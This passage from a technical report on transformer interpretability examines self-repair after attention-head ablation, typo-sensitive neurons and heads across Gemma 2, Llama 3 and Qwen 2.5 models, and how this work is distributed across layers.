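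If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. On average, self-repair made up for only part of the loss. It also varied widely between tokens, even for the same head, and was sometimes larger than the head's original effect.

Some of it comes from normalisation. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the length of the vector. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds, the change is

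$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the rescaling adds 0.20 and removing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

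Neurons that oppose the head also contribute to repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons often account for much of this repair, but they differ between prompts. Neither process requires any component to detect that something is missing.

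### Backups and counterweights

Some heads do look like backups. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much to copy the name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's 2.57-logit preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

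To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of switching off each head, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking places a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. The same approach could strengthen the head test on number sequences. After making one layer's attention uniform, researchers could check whether heads in the other nine layers become more important.

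Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when something fails. They studied four models that judge whether statements are true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal from these neurons, from 1 in the intact model, through 0, where it no longer distinguishes true from false, to −1, where it matches the opposite statement. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict:

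$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 components the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope $\gamma_r$, which was negative for 52 of them. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 counterweights because they push against the signal in the intact model and push less as it weakens. On this account, ablation only reduces an opposition that was already there. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the team could test follow the same rule, and all seven are counterweights.

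The evidence for a gradual response is good within the range the team tested, since lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at two others. But they chose components whose output promotes or suppresses words related to truth and falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. They found that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response in their models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% estimate, because removing a head tends to shorten the stream, while replacing the signal with its opposite, as they did, may not.

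### Why self-repair differs from repairing a typo

When a researcher removes a head, the prompt still contains the name "Mary", and any other head that can attend to it can copy it. When a typo turns "young" into "youneg", every component, including any backups, has to work from the damaged input. The model can recover the word only from the remaining letters, the context and what it learned in training. Garg and Beck also treat missing heads and typos as related but distinct problems. Training can favour typo repair directly because ordinary text contains many misspellings, but self-repair is more likely to be a side effect of something else, since a language model normally runs with all its heads.

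Some of the same processes could still reduce the harm from a typo. If a misspelling weakens the signal from "young", anything that counteracts that signal should weaken as well, so the damage to the answer would be smaller than the loss of signal suggests. The model wouldn't need to join fragments or draw on more context than usual. The studies of self-repair didn't use misspelt prompts, so this remains a hypothesis.

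Self-repair also seems to vary with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the name-completion task to compare six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. They removed heads until the direct loss was 0.5 logits. The 410M model made up for the whole loss, while the 12B model was still about 0.38 logits worse off. One reason is that certain heads lower the correct name's score even when no heads have been removed, by about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one. The small model can therefore make up for more of the loss by reducing this suppression.

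The 12B model still has working backups. When Gupta and colleagues prevented selected backup heads from responding, the loss grew by about 0.30 logits. But its heads as a whole offset much less of the damage than those in the smaller models. This result comes from a single task with fixed sentence templates and may not hold for misspelt words. If the trend extends to much smaller models, self-repair could hide much of the damage in the ten-layer number model, which has only about 4 million parameters. The same component could also look more important in a large model than in a small one simply because the rest of the large model makes up for less of its loss.

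## What is lost when heads or neurons are switched off, in small and large models

Typo neurons and typo heads are named for reacting to typos. Tsuji and colleagues switched them off to test whether they also repair damaged words. If the neurons repaired words, the researchers expected accuracy without them to fall sharply on definitions with a typo and stay the same on clean ones. But all ten models also did worse on clean definitions without their typo neurons. Half of the models could hardly answer at all without 1.5% of their heads, even when those heads were chosen at random.

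### Results for all ten models

For each model, the team used 100 randomly chosen definitions to identify the typo neurons or typo heads and tested the model on the rest. That left 4,900 definitions for the Gemma and Qwen models and presumably 900 for the Llama models, whose sets were smaller. The team switched off the top 0.5% of neurons or the top 1.5% of heads. For comparison, they separately switched off the same number of random neurons or heads. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean definitions, then on definitions with one typo.

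| Model | Intact | No typo neurons | No random neurons | No typo heads | No random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.87 / 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.46 | 0.91 / 0.61 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
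| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.09 / 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.39 / 0.37 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.94 | 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
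| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.16 |

The February 2025 preprint by Tsuji and colleagues has the same numbers as the version published that November. Both label the neuron results for Qwen 2.5 14B as head results, evidently by mistake, because the model's head results appear separately and are far lower.

In every model, removing typo neurons lowered both accuracies more than removing random neurons did, so the score identifies neurons that matter for this task. But part of that gap may arise because the score uses raw activations. Very active neurons tend to add more to the residual stream, so removing them would probably do more harm than removing random neurons even if they had nothing to do with typos. Random neurons with similar activity would have been a fairer comparison.

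The paper also claims that removing random neurons did not reduce typo accuracy in any model. That is true to within a point for nine of the ten models, but Llama 3.2 1B's typo accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.61, and its clean accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.91. Removing its typo neurons lowered typo accuracy by 23 points, to 0.46, so removing random neurons caused a loss about a third as large.

The head results are less consistent. Removing typo heads did more harm than removing random heads in Gemma 2 2B and the two smaller Qwen models, but less harm in Gemma 2 9B and 27B. The difference is largest in Qwen 2.5 3B, which still answered 97% of clean definitions correctly without the random heads but only 46% without the typo heads. In the other five models, removing either set left every accuracy at 18% or lower.

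### How much of the loss is specific to typos

Suppose a component only does general work, such as recalling words from definitions. Removing it should break roughly the same share of answers whether or not the definition contains a typo. Typo accuracy would then fall in proportion to clean accuracy, and this ratio would stay the same:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with a typo}}{\text{accuracy without a typo}}$$

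If the component also repairs typos, switching it off should lower the ratio. Tsuji and colleagues don't report this ratio, so the values below are calculated for this report from their rounded accuracies. A dash marks cases where clean accuracy fell below 0.2, which is too low for the ratio to mean much.

| Model | Intact | No typo neurons | No random neurons | No typo heads | No random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
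| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 | – | – |
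| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.97 | – | – |

Removing typo neurons lowered the ratio in Qwen 2.5 3B, 14B and 32B, and in Llama 3.2 1B. In the three Qwen models, the ratio fell by five to seven points, while removing random neurons changed it by at most one point. The Llama result is less convincing because removing random neurons also lowered the ratio and the test set was smaller. In the other six models, including all three Gemma models, the ratio stayed about the same or rose.

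General damage accounts for most of the loss, even in models where part of the loss is specific to typos. With its typo neurons switched off, Qwen 2.5 3B has an accuracy of 0.84 on clean inputs. If the damage were purely general, its typo accuracy would fall from 0.92 to about 0.77 (0.92 × 0.84). It actually falls to 0.71, so about 6 of the 21 points lost are specific to typos. The same calculation gives about 5 of 13 points for the 14B model and 4 of 11 for the 32B model.

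For typo heads, the ratio fell in only two of the five models where it can be interpreted. In Gemma 2 9B it fell from 0.93 to 0.91, but this is weak evidence because removing random neurons from the same model raised it by four points. In Qwen 2.5 3B it fell from 0.92 to 0.89, but removing random heads also lowered it, to 0.91. That model lost 51 points of typo accuracy without its typo heads, and general damage explains about 50 of them. These heads clearly matter for answering the questions, but there is very little sign that they matter more when a word is misspelt.

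Tsuji and colleagues focus on Gemma 2 in the main text and report the other model families in the appendix. By this measure, Gemma 2 provides no evidence that typo neurons repair typos, and the best evidence comes from the models in the appendix.

### Why a higher ratio doesn't rule out repair

In Gemma 2 2B, removing typo heads raised the ratio from 0.86 to 0.93. This is probably because some definitions are fragile, so a typo and a missing head tend to break the same answers. The model is unlikely to have become better at handling typos after losing heads that react to them.

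For every 100 definitions that the intact model answers correctly when they are clean, it answers 86 when they contain a typo. Without its typo heads, it answers 81 of the clean ones and 75 of those with typos. If removing the heads and adding typos broke answers independently, about 70 should survive both. If the 14 answers that typos break were all among the 19 that removing the heads breaks, 81 should survive. The result of 75 could reflect a partial overlap and no role for the heads in repair, or a larger overlap and some loss of repair. Removing the typo heads raised the ratio of typo accuracy to clean accuracy, but removing random heads also raised it, to 0.92, so the rise probably has little to do with typo heads.

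The test sets make such a rise more likely because they include only definitions that the intact model answered correctly. Disturbing the model can therefore only lower clean accuracy, but it can also raise typo accuracy by happening to correct a wrong answer. A fall in the ratio is thus better evidence than a rise, because a rise leaves open whether the missing components repaired anything.

Some of the damage on clean definitions may also come from losing neurons that help a model interpret unusual word fragments, whether or not a typo caused them. WordNet definitions contain rare words such as "Plantaginaceae", which a tokenizer will usually split into several pieces, so these neurons would be useful even on clean text. Tsuji and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the fall in clean accuracy, that typo neurons also process general features of grammar and word structure.

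The split inputs could have clarified this, but the paper uses them only to select components and doesn't report accuracy on them after ablation. If removing the typo neurons of Qwen 2.5 3B hurt accuracy on "y / oung" as much as on "you / neg", the neurons would be handling broken words in general. If it hurt accuracy only on "you / neg", they would be handling the misspelling specifically.

### Why heads and neurons can't be compared directly

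Removing heads usually did more damage than removing neurons, but we can't conclude from the two columns that heads matter more. The team removed different shares of the two, and the units themselves are very different. In Gemma 2 2B, 1.5% of the heads is three heads, while 0.5% of the neurons is more than a thousand neurons. A head can also write in many directions, while a neuron can write in only one. A fair comparison would need a common measure of how much the team removed, such as the size of the change in the residual stream.

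The team also removed heads and neurons differently. Zeroing a neuron's output is unambiguous, but the team removed heads by setting "all attention scores" to zero, which could mean two things. If these are the final attention weights, the head's output is zero. If they are the scores from which the model computes the weights, every available position gets the same weight, because $\exp(0) = 1$, and the head outputs an average over those positions.

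The difference could matter a good deal for idle heads, which attend mostly to the opening marker. Setting such a head's output to zero should do little harm. Forcing it to attend evenly would make it add a blend of the whole prompt at every position, where before it added almost nothing. Random heads would then do harm because of what they add, and the loss would be a poor measure of what they normally contribute.

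Chance may also explain some of the differences in the table. Tsuji and colleagues assigned the typos at random but ran each experiment only once, and the table gives one random set of heads and one random set of neurons per model. Garg and Beck, by contrast, drew three random subsets of heads for each subset size they tested. With 4,900 definitions, sampling error should usually move an accuracy of 0.93 by less than one percentage point. Yet the typo accuracy of Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.93 to 0.96 when Tsuji and colleagues removed random neurons. Either removing those neurons helped, or something else varied between the runs, such as the placement of the typos. Differences of two or three points elsewhere in the table are therefore also weak evidence of an effect.

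The selection of components is also noisier here, because scores from 100 definitions have about seven times the sampling error of scores from 5,000. Testing on different definitions was good practice because it kept the team from choosing components that matter only for the test items. But some of the heads and neurons they removed might not have qualified if they had calculated the scores on the full set.

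### Why some models collapse

The largest effects in the table are the least informative about typos because they come from models that failed on nearly everything after losing 1.5% of their heads. These were all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that this broad failure makes it difficult to judge how important typo heads are in these models.

With ten random heads out of 672 switched off, Llama 3.2 3B wrote "far(11)2\1\" for "a person who operates a farm". For the definition of "bridge", it wrote "bridge" followed by a long run of "and". It shortened "solar" to "s" and "apartment" to "ap", and completed "Irish" as "Ir" followed by repetitions of "hell". Gemma 2 9B made much more ordinary mistakes with random heads switched off, such as "install" for "reinstall" and "Tudor" for "Edwardian".

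Eight of the nine broken outputs in the paper begin with the correct letter or letters, so the model may have identified the right word and then failed to write it out. In one case, the definition of "Irish" contained the misspelling "Irelandq" and the model still began its answer with "Ir", so whatever it needed to cope with the typo may still have been working. Nine examples are too few to establish this, but measuring the probability of the answer's first token, instead of requiring the whole word, would be an easy way to check.

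Tsuji and colleagues consider it unlikely that the collapse occurred because the random sets happened to include a vital head, since the broken outputs often appeared again when they drew new random heads. If a model had five vital heads, a random 1.5% of its heads would include at least one of them only about 7% of the time, yet five of the ten models collapsed. The chance would reach one half only if a model had about 50 vital heads.

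The team suggests instead that these models rely on most of their heads working at once because they were trained without dropout, so no parts were switched off during training. They point out that this can't be the full explanation, since the models that kept working with parts switched off were also trained without dropout.

Replacing heads' outputs with their averages does far less damage to a similar model, Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) mainly studied induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. As a control, they also ablated random heads, replacing each head's output with its average over 500 samples of ordinary text. Ablating 3% of the heads this way, twice the share that Tsuji and colleagues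 removed, lowered accuracy by at most 12.7 percentage points on any of their pattern-recognition tasks. On one task, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.3%. These figures are averages over three random sets of heads, each tested with three selections of examples.

Other differences between the two experiments probably make this contrast look larger. Crosbie and Shutova asked the model to choose between two or four labels, so it had a reasonable chance of guessing correctly and never had to write out a word. A model that writes "bridgeandandand" might still rank two labels correctly. They also drew their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads, which probably excluded the first layer, where damage can affect everything that follows. Still, their result makes it doubtful that an 8B Llama model depends on nearly every head. The smaller, informal test in *Tracing Typos in LLMs* is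 consistent with this, since switching off one head in Llama 3.2 1B had no noticeable effect on clean text.

Averaging also showed which heads mattered. On a task where Llama 3 8B had to recognise repeated letters, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 59.7% without the top 1% of induction heads, but only to 85.9% without random heads. When Crosbie and Shutova blocked only the induction heads' characteristic attention pattern, accuracy fell to 65.3%. Typo heads need the same kind of test. Blocking only the changes in attention that a typo causes would leave the heads' other functions largely intact, so a loss of accuracy would be much easier to attribute to repair.

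### Larger models usually cope better with typos

Even before any heads or neurons are switched off, larger models in all three families lose fewer correct answers to a single typo, except that Qwen 2.5 does no better at 7B than at 3B.

The method may exaggerate the benefit of size. Tsuji and colleagues placed the typos in the tokens that matter most for the answer, but they estimated this importance with the smallest model that uses the same tokenizer. For the Gemma family, this was the 2B model. The 27B model may rely on other words in the definition, in which case the typos would affect it less even if it were no better at repair.

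Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison without this bias in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. They chose words at random, favouring longer ones, and added mistakes that people make on a keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key. They tested 18 models in 12 languages on tasks that included reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. With one typo for every ten words, the scores of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models fell by 9.9% at 1B, 5.7% at 4B and 3.7% at 12B, relative to their scores on clean text. The losses of the OLMo 2 models also shrank with size, from 9.5% at 1B to less than 5% at 13B. Qwen3 was again an exception, losing 5.7% at 1.7B, 8.2% at 4B and 5.7% at 8B.

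The small loss for the smallest Qwen3 model may be partly due to guessing, since a model that often guesses on multiple-choice questions has fewer points to lose when a typo confuses it. With that caveat, two quite different studies both found that size usually helps but doesn't guarantee robustness.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the kind of typo matters. On mathematics problems with a typo rate of 70%, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% with keyboard errors and 12.0% with random errors. They suggest that this is because training data contains many human typos. Tsuji and colleagues used less familiar typos, in which a random letter or digit can turn "swan" into "s5wan". Their ablations may therefore understate what heads and neurons do for more common misspellings.

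### Two readings of the same Gemma results

Tsuji and colleagues interpret the effect of model size differently in the two versions of their study. In the February 2025 preprint, they concluded that typo heads matter less in larger models. In the version published in November 2025, they argue that a few specific heads fix typos in the smaller model, while many heads share the work in larger ones. They based both conclusions on the same Gemma 2 results. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, first on clean definitions and then on definitions with a typo.

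| Model | Heads removed | Loss without typo heads | Loss without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 19 / 11 | 13 / 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 11 / 12 | 20 / 17 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22 | 31 / 28 | 65 / 62 |

The preprint's reading is correct only as a comparison with random heads. Switching off typo heads does more harm than switching off random heads in the 2B model and less in the other two. But the largest model's typo accuracy falls the most when its typo heads are switched off, by 28 points compared with 11 in the smallest, so these numbers don't show that typo heads are unimportant in Gemma 2 27B.

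There is less support for the stronger published interpretation, that the damage from removing random heads shows many heads help to fix typos. Without 22 random heads, the 27B model answered 35% of clean definitions and 33% of those with a typo, so the ratio stayed close to its original 0.95. If many heads are necessary, they are necessary for answering the question at all. The claim about the smaller model has the same weakness. Without three typo heads, Gemma 2 2B lost more clean answers than typo answers, and the result was only five or six points from that of removing one random set of three heads.

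The Qwen results make the role of size even less clear. At 7B, removing typo heads still did more harm than removing random ones, the opposite of what happened in Gemma 2 9B. The gap shrank from 47 points of typo accuracy at 3B to 16 at 7B, mostly because removing random heads lowered typo accuracy by 4 points in the 3B model and 39 in the 7B model. Each model was tested with only one random set, so this difference could reflect either size or luck. The 14B and 32B models collapsed, so their results can't resolve this.

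In the smallest Gemma 2 model, switching off the heads that react most to typos does more harm than switching off a random set, but in the two larger models it does less. These results don't show how many heads take part in repair at any size. The weaker self-repair that Gupta and colleagues found in larger Pythia models could also explain part of the difference between sizes.

The trend is somewhat clearer for typo neurons. Removing them lowers Gemma 2's clean accuracy by 16 points at 2B, 7 at 9B and 4 at 27B. The loss falls from 16 points at 3B to 7 at 32B in Qwen 2.5, and in Llama it is 27 points at 1B, 13 at 3B and 17 at 8B. Larger models therefore depend less on these neurons for the task in general. The part of the loss specific to typos doesn't shrink in the same way. In Qwen 2.5 it is about 6 points at 3B, absent at 7B, about 5 points at 14B and about 4 at 32B. Its absence at 7B has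 no obvious explanation, and repeating the experiment with new typos would show whether it is real.

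## How the work is spread over early, middle and late layers

The ablations removed typo neurons or typo heads from all depths at once, so they don't show which layers do the repair. To investigate that question, Tsuji and colleagues counted the typo neurons in each layer. They interpreted the counts using an account of what different layers do from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which studied ordinary text without considering typos. Much of what Tsuji and colleagues conclude about depth depends on that account.

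### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad and colleagues deleted layers one at a time by setting their output to zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged at that step. They also swapped neighbouring layers, so that layers 1-2-3-4-5 might run in the order 1-2-4-3-5. They tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token without retraining. Deleting a middle layer did little harm, and swapping two neighbouring ones did even less.

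The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or swapping it ruined the predictions in every model, leaving them spread thinly over the vocabulary. In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as bad, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. *No Free Swap* (2026) tested GPT-2 Medium on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the exact last word of a passage. It kept 90.8% of its accuracy without layer 5 but scored zero without the first layer (layer 0).

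However, the robustness of middle layers depends on the task. *No Free Swap* also reports results for Qwen3-8B with one of its 36 layers removed, chosen because it seemed interchangeable with another. The model kept 95.7% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, where it only has to choose between endings, but 74.9% on LAMBADA, where it has to write out one particular word. Identifying "cygnet" from a definition is more like LAMBADA, so middle layers may matter more for the typo experiments than the general figures suggest.

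### The four stages

From these tests and several measurements inside the models, Lad and colleagues propose that a transformer works in four stages. The depths in the table are approximate.

| Stage | Depth | Evidence about attention | Evidence about MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | First few layers | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and some join the pieces of words | Earlier studies found neurons that respond to particular token sequences |
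| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Attention reaches further back | Earlier studies placed stored facts in middle MLP layers |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the midpoint | Attention is less local still | Neurons that promote particular next tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Roughly the last tenth | Little direct evidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs grow |

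The detokenisation experiment compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form a word, such as "circumnavigate", with sequences that don't end in a multi-token word. In Pythia 2.8B, head 5 in layer 2 carries information to the last token of the word, which attends most strongly to the word's first token. The comparison sequences don't show this pattern.

Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. That can't be strictly true of every model, because the first layer also has attention heads. The head that appeared to correct "comptuer" in the informal test is in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, which Lad and colleagues also studied. Some of the damage from deleting the first layer could therefore come from the model losing some of its ability to join tokens.

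To study feature engineering, the team trained linear classifiers to tell whether a word, such as "bank", has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers. The logit lens still gave very uncertain next-token predictions there, so the model seems to represent a word's meaning before using it to predict the next token.

The next two stages concern that choice. A neuron adds a vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, and the matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into logits, so $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ gives the neuron's direct effect on every token in the vocabulary. A "prediction neuron" has little effect on most tokens but strongly raises the logits of a few, while a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are densest at about 85% of depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. Running a block of five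 layers from the second half of a model twice made the final predictions more certain, which fits the idea that late layers sharpen the output.

The measurements partly explain why the table could suggest that heads work early and neurons work late. The method for classifying neurons finds only those that directly affect particular output tokens. It would miss a neuron that combines "you" and "neg" for later layers to use if that neuron had no such direct effect.

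Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the conference version, calls the account a hypothesis in its abstract. The caution about individual tokens matters here because a damaged word may well take longer to process than an intact one.

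A later study, *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), supports this kind of division. It skipped or repeated blocks of layers in Qwen3-8B and found boundaries at layers 6 and 25, or about 17% and 69% of depth. Accuracy collapsed when a skipped or repeated block crossed the first boundary. Skipping layers past the second boundary did little harm.

### Where the typo neurons are

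Tsuji and colleagues divide each model into early layers (the first fifth), middle layers (the next three fifths) and late layers (the last fifth). When the input has one typo, Gemma 2 has many typo neurons in the early layers, while the Llama 3 family and Qwen 2.5 have many in the late layers. All ten models have many in the middle layers. In their preprint, they also wrote that Gemma 2 has few in the late layers and that the early layers of the 9B and 27B models have the most, but they left both statements out of the published version.

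Tsuji and colleagues think Gemma 2 fixes typos through detokenisation, while the other two families use "retokenisation", Elhage and colleagues' term for the conversion of whole words back into tokens in late layers. They count both processes as local because both concern the tokens of a single word. They also see late typo neurons as a natural part of residual sharpening, with the typo as the noise that the model removes.

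The word that a model retokenises is normally one it is about to write, though. In the swan example that would be "cygnet", and converting "cygnet" into tokens doesn't require the model to do anything about "youneg". The late band is also a poor match for residual sharpening, since prediction neurons are at their densest at 85% of depth, inside that band. And attention becomes less local with depth in the models that Lad and colleagues measured. (They measured distance between tokens, however, and not whether two tokens belong to the same word.)

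The architecture imposes a stricter limit on what late neurons can repair. Whatever a neuron adds at "neg" can reach the position before the answer only through attention heads in later layers. No heads come after the last layer, so a neuron there that is active only at "neg" can't affect the answer. For a neuron a few layers earlier, only a few layers of heads remain to carry its output forward. Garg and Beck found a related shift with depth, from damaged positions to undamaged ones. A late typo neuron that helps the model write "cygnet" therefore probably acts at the position before the answer, too late to reconstruct "young" for the rest of the model to use.

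Late neurons could still become active at "neg" without repairing anything. At that position, the late layers are predicting the next token of the definition, which is "swan". The prediction after "a youneg" probably differs from the one after "a young" and is probably less certain. Neurons that promote or suppress candidates would respond to this difference, and the typo-neuron score would count them.

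The score uses raw activations, which may also favour late layers. Lad and colleagues found that MLP outputs grow towards the end of the model, including in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, which both teams studied. Late neurons may therefore simply be more active, although the size of an MLP layer's output also depends on its output weights. Dividing each neuron's score by the neuron's normal variation would show how much of the late cluster remains.

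Lad and colleagues did not study any Gemma model, so there is no direct evidence that Gemma 2 has the same stages at the same depths. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that the difference between the families may come from training methods or data, but say the reason is unclear.

### Where the typo heads are

Typo heads differ between families in a similar way, but only in roughly the first tenth of the layers. There, Gemma 2 has some heads with large scores, while the Llama 3 family and Qwen 2.5 have hardly any. Gemma 2 therefore responds to typos early in both its attention and its MLP layers. The heads may influence the neurons, because a head that attends differently passes different information to the neurons after it. From the second layer onwards, the heads may also be influenced by neurons in earlier layers.

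Llama's early heads may still respond to damaged words, even though none were identified as typo heads. The two heads that Wang and colleagues singled out in the lowest layer of Llama 3.2 1B may respond the same way to all split words, in which case the typo-head score would not detect them. The model families may therefore differ in whether their early heads distinguish typos from other split words, rather than in whether those heads help repair typos.

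### What changes with 16 typos

When Tsuji and colleagues increased the number of typos from one to 16, the share of typo neurons in the late layers of Llama and Qwen grew even larger, leaving few in other layers. But they noted that their selection rule could cause this. They always took the top 0.5% of neurons, so a neuron could be excluded just because others now ranked above it.

Suppose that with one typo, the lowest score on the list is 0.4 and a middle-layer neuron scores 0.5. With 16 typos, that neuron still scores 0.5, but so many late-layer neurons score above 1 that it drops off the list. To avoid this, the team used the lowest qualifying score from the one-typo experiment as a fixed threshold and counted every neuron that reached it.

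Under the fixed threshold, the number of typo neurons in Llama and Qwen rose in the late layers and also rose considerably in the middle layers. The middle layers had therefore seemed to empty largely because of the ranking. In Gemma 2, the number fell in the early layers and rose in the late layers even with this threshold. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the balance between early and late layers can shift.

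The fixed threshold solves one problem, but averaging over positions still causes another. With one typo, the score usually covers three positions: the two pieces of the damaged word and the position before the answer. With 16 damaged words of two pieces each, it covers 33. A neuron with an activation of 2.4 at the last piece of every damaged word and zero elsewhere would average 0.80 with one typo and 1.16 with 16, although its response to each damaged word hasn't changed. If a neuron instead has that activation only at the position before the answer, its average falls from 0.80 to 0.07.

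Because the scores are averaged, more neurons could pass the threshold, and the highest scores could rise, without any neuron responding more strongly to a given typo. The team, however, takes the higher scores as evidence of a stronger response. The averaging also means that the late neurons that score highly with 16 typos are almost certainly active at the damaged words, where late neurons have the least influence on the answer. It is therefore doubtful that they repair the typos.

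The fall in Gemma 2's early layers needs a different explanation, since the averaging should raise the scores of neurons that respond to fragments. The fall may come from which words are damaged. The single typo is always in the most important token, but 16 typos also damage less important ones, perhaps including "of" and "or", and early neurons may respond less to those. Alternatively, early layers may actually do less when much of the text is damaged. Scoring the same word with and without other typos around it would distinguish these explanations.

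The total number of typo neurons grew in most models but not in Gemma 2 27B or Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest Gemma and Qwen models in the study. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that typo neurons in larger models can fix typos regardless of how many there are. A steady count is weak support for this, because it measures only how many neurons reach a certain score, not whether they fix anything. All the models also lose accuracy as typos accumulate.

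### Repaired and failed examples

Comparing 100 correct answers to misspelt definitions with 100 wrong ones is more informative, because it relates layer depth to whether the answer was correct. The table shows in which layers Tsuji and colleagues found more typo neurons for each group.

| Model | More typo neurons when the answer is correct | More typo neurons when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
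| Gemma 2 2B | Early middle layers (about 0.2 to 0.4 of depth) | Centre of the middle layers |
| Gemma 2 9B | Early middle layers | Early layers |
| Gemma 2 27B | Early middle layers | Early layers |

The early middle layers are the only ones associated with success in all three models. This is the best evidence that typo neurons at a particular depth help with repair, and it is fairly consistent with the work on split words. Kaplan and colleagues could get Llama 2 7B to write out many split words from vectors in its sixth to eighth layers, close to the start of this range.

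Tsuji and colleagues interpret Gemma 2 as fixing typos through detokenisation because its typo neurons in the early layers set it apart. Yet in the two larger models, these neurons are more common when the repair fails, which counts against that interpretation. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that some of the neurons have other roles and that their activity interferes with recognising the word. The neurons may also respond to unusually misleading fragments, which would be harder to repair whatever the neurons did.

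In the 2B model, the middle layers don't behave as one unit either. Typo neurons at 0.2 to 0.4 of the model's depth are associated with success, while those a little deeper are associated with failure, so a count over the whole middle band mixes the two groups. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the strong activity in the centre of this model comes from neurons that the typos have damaged.

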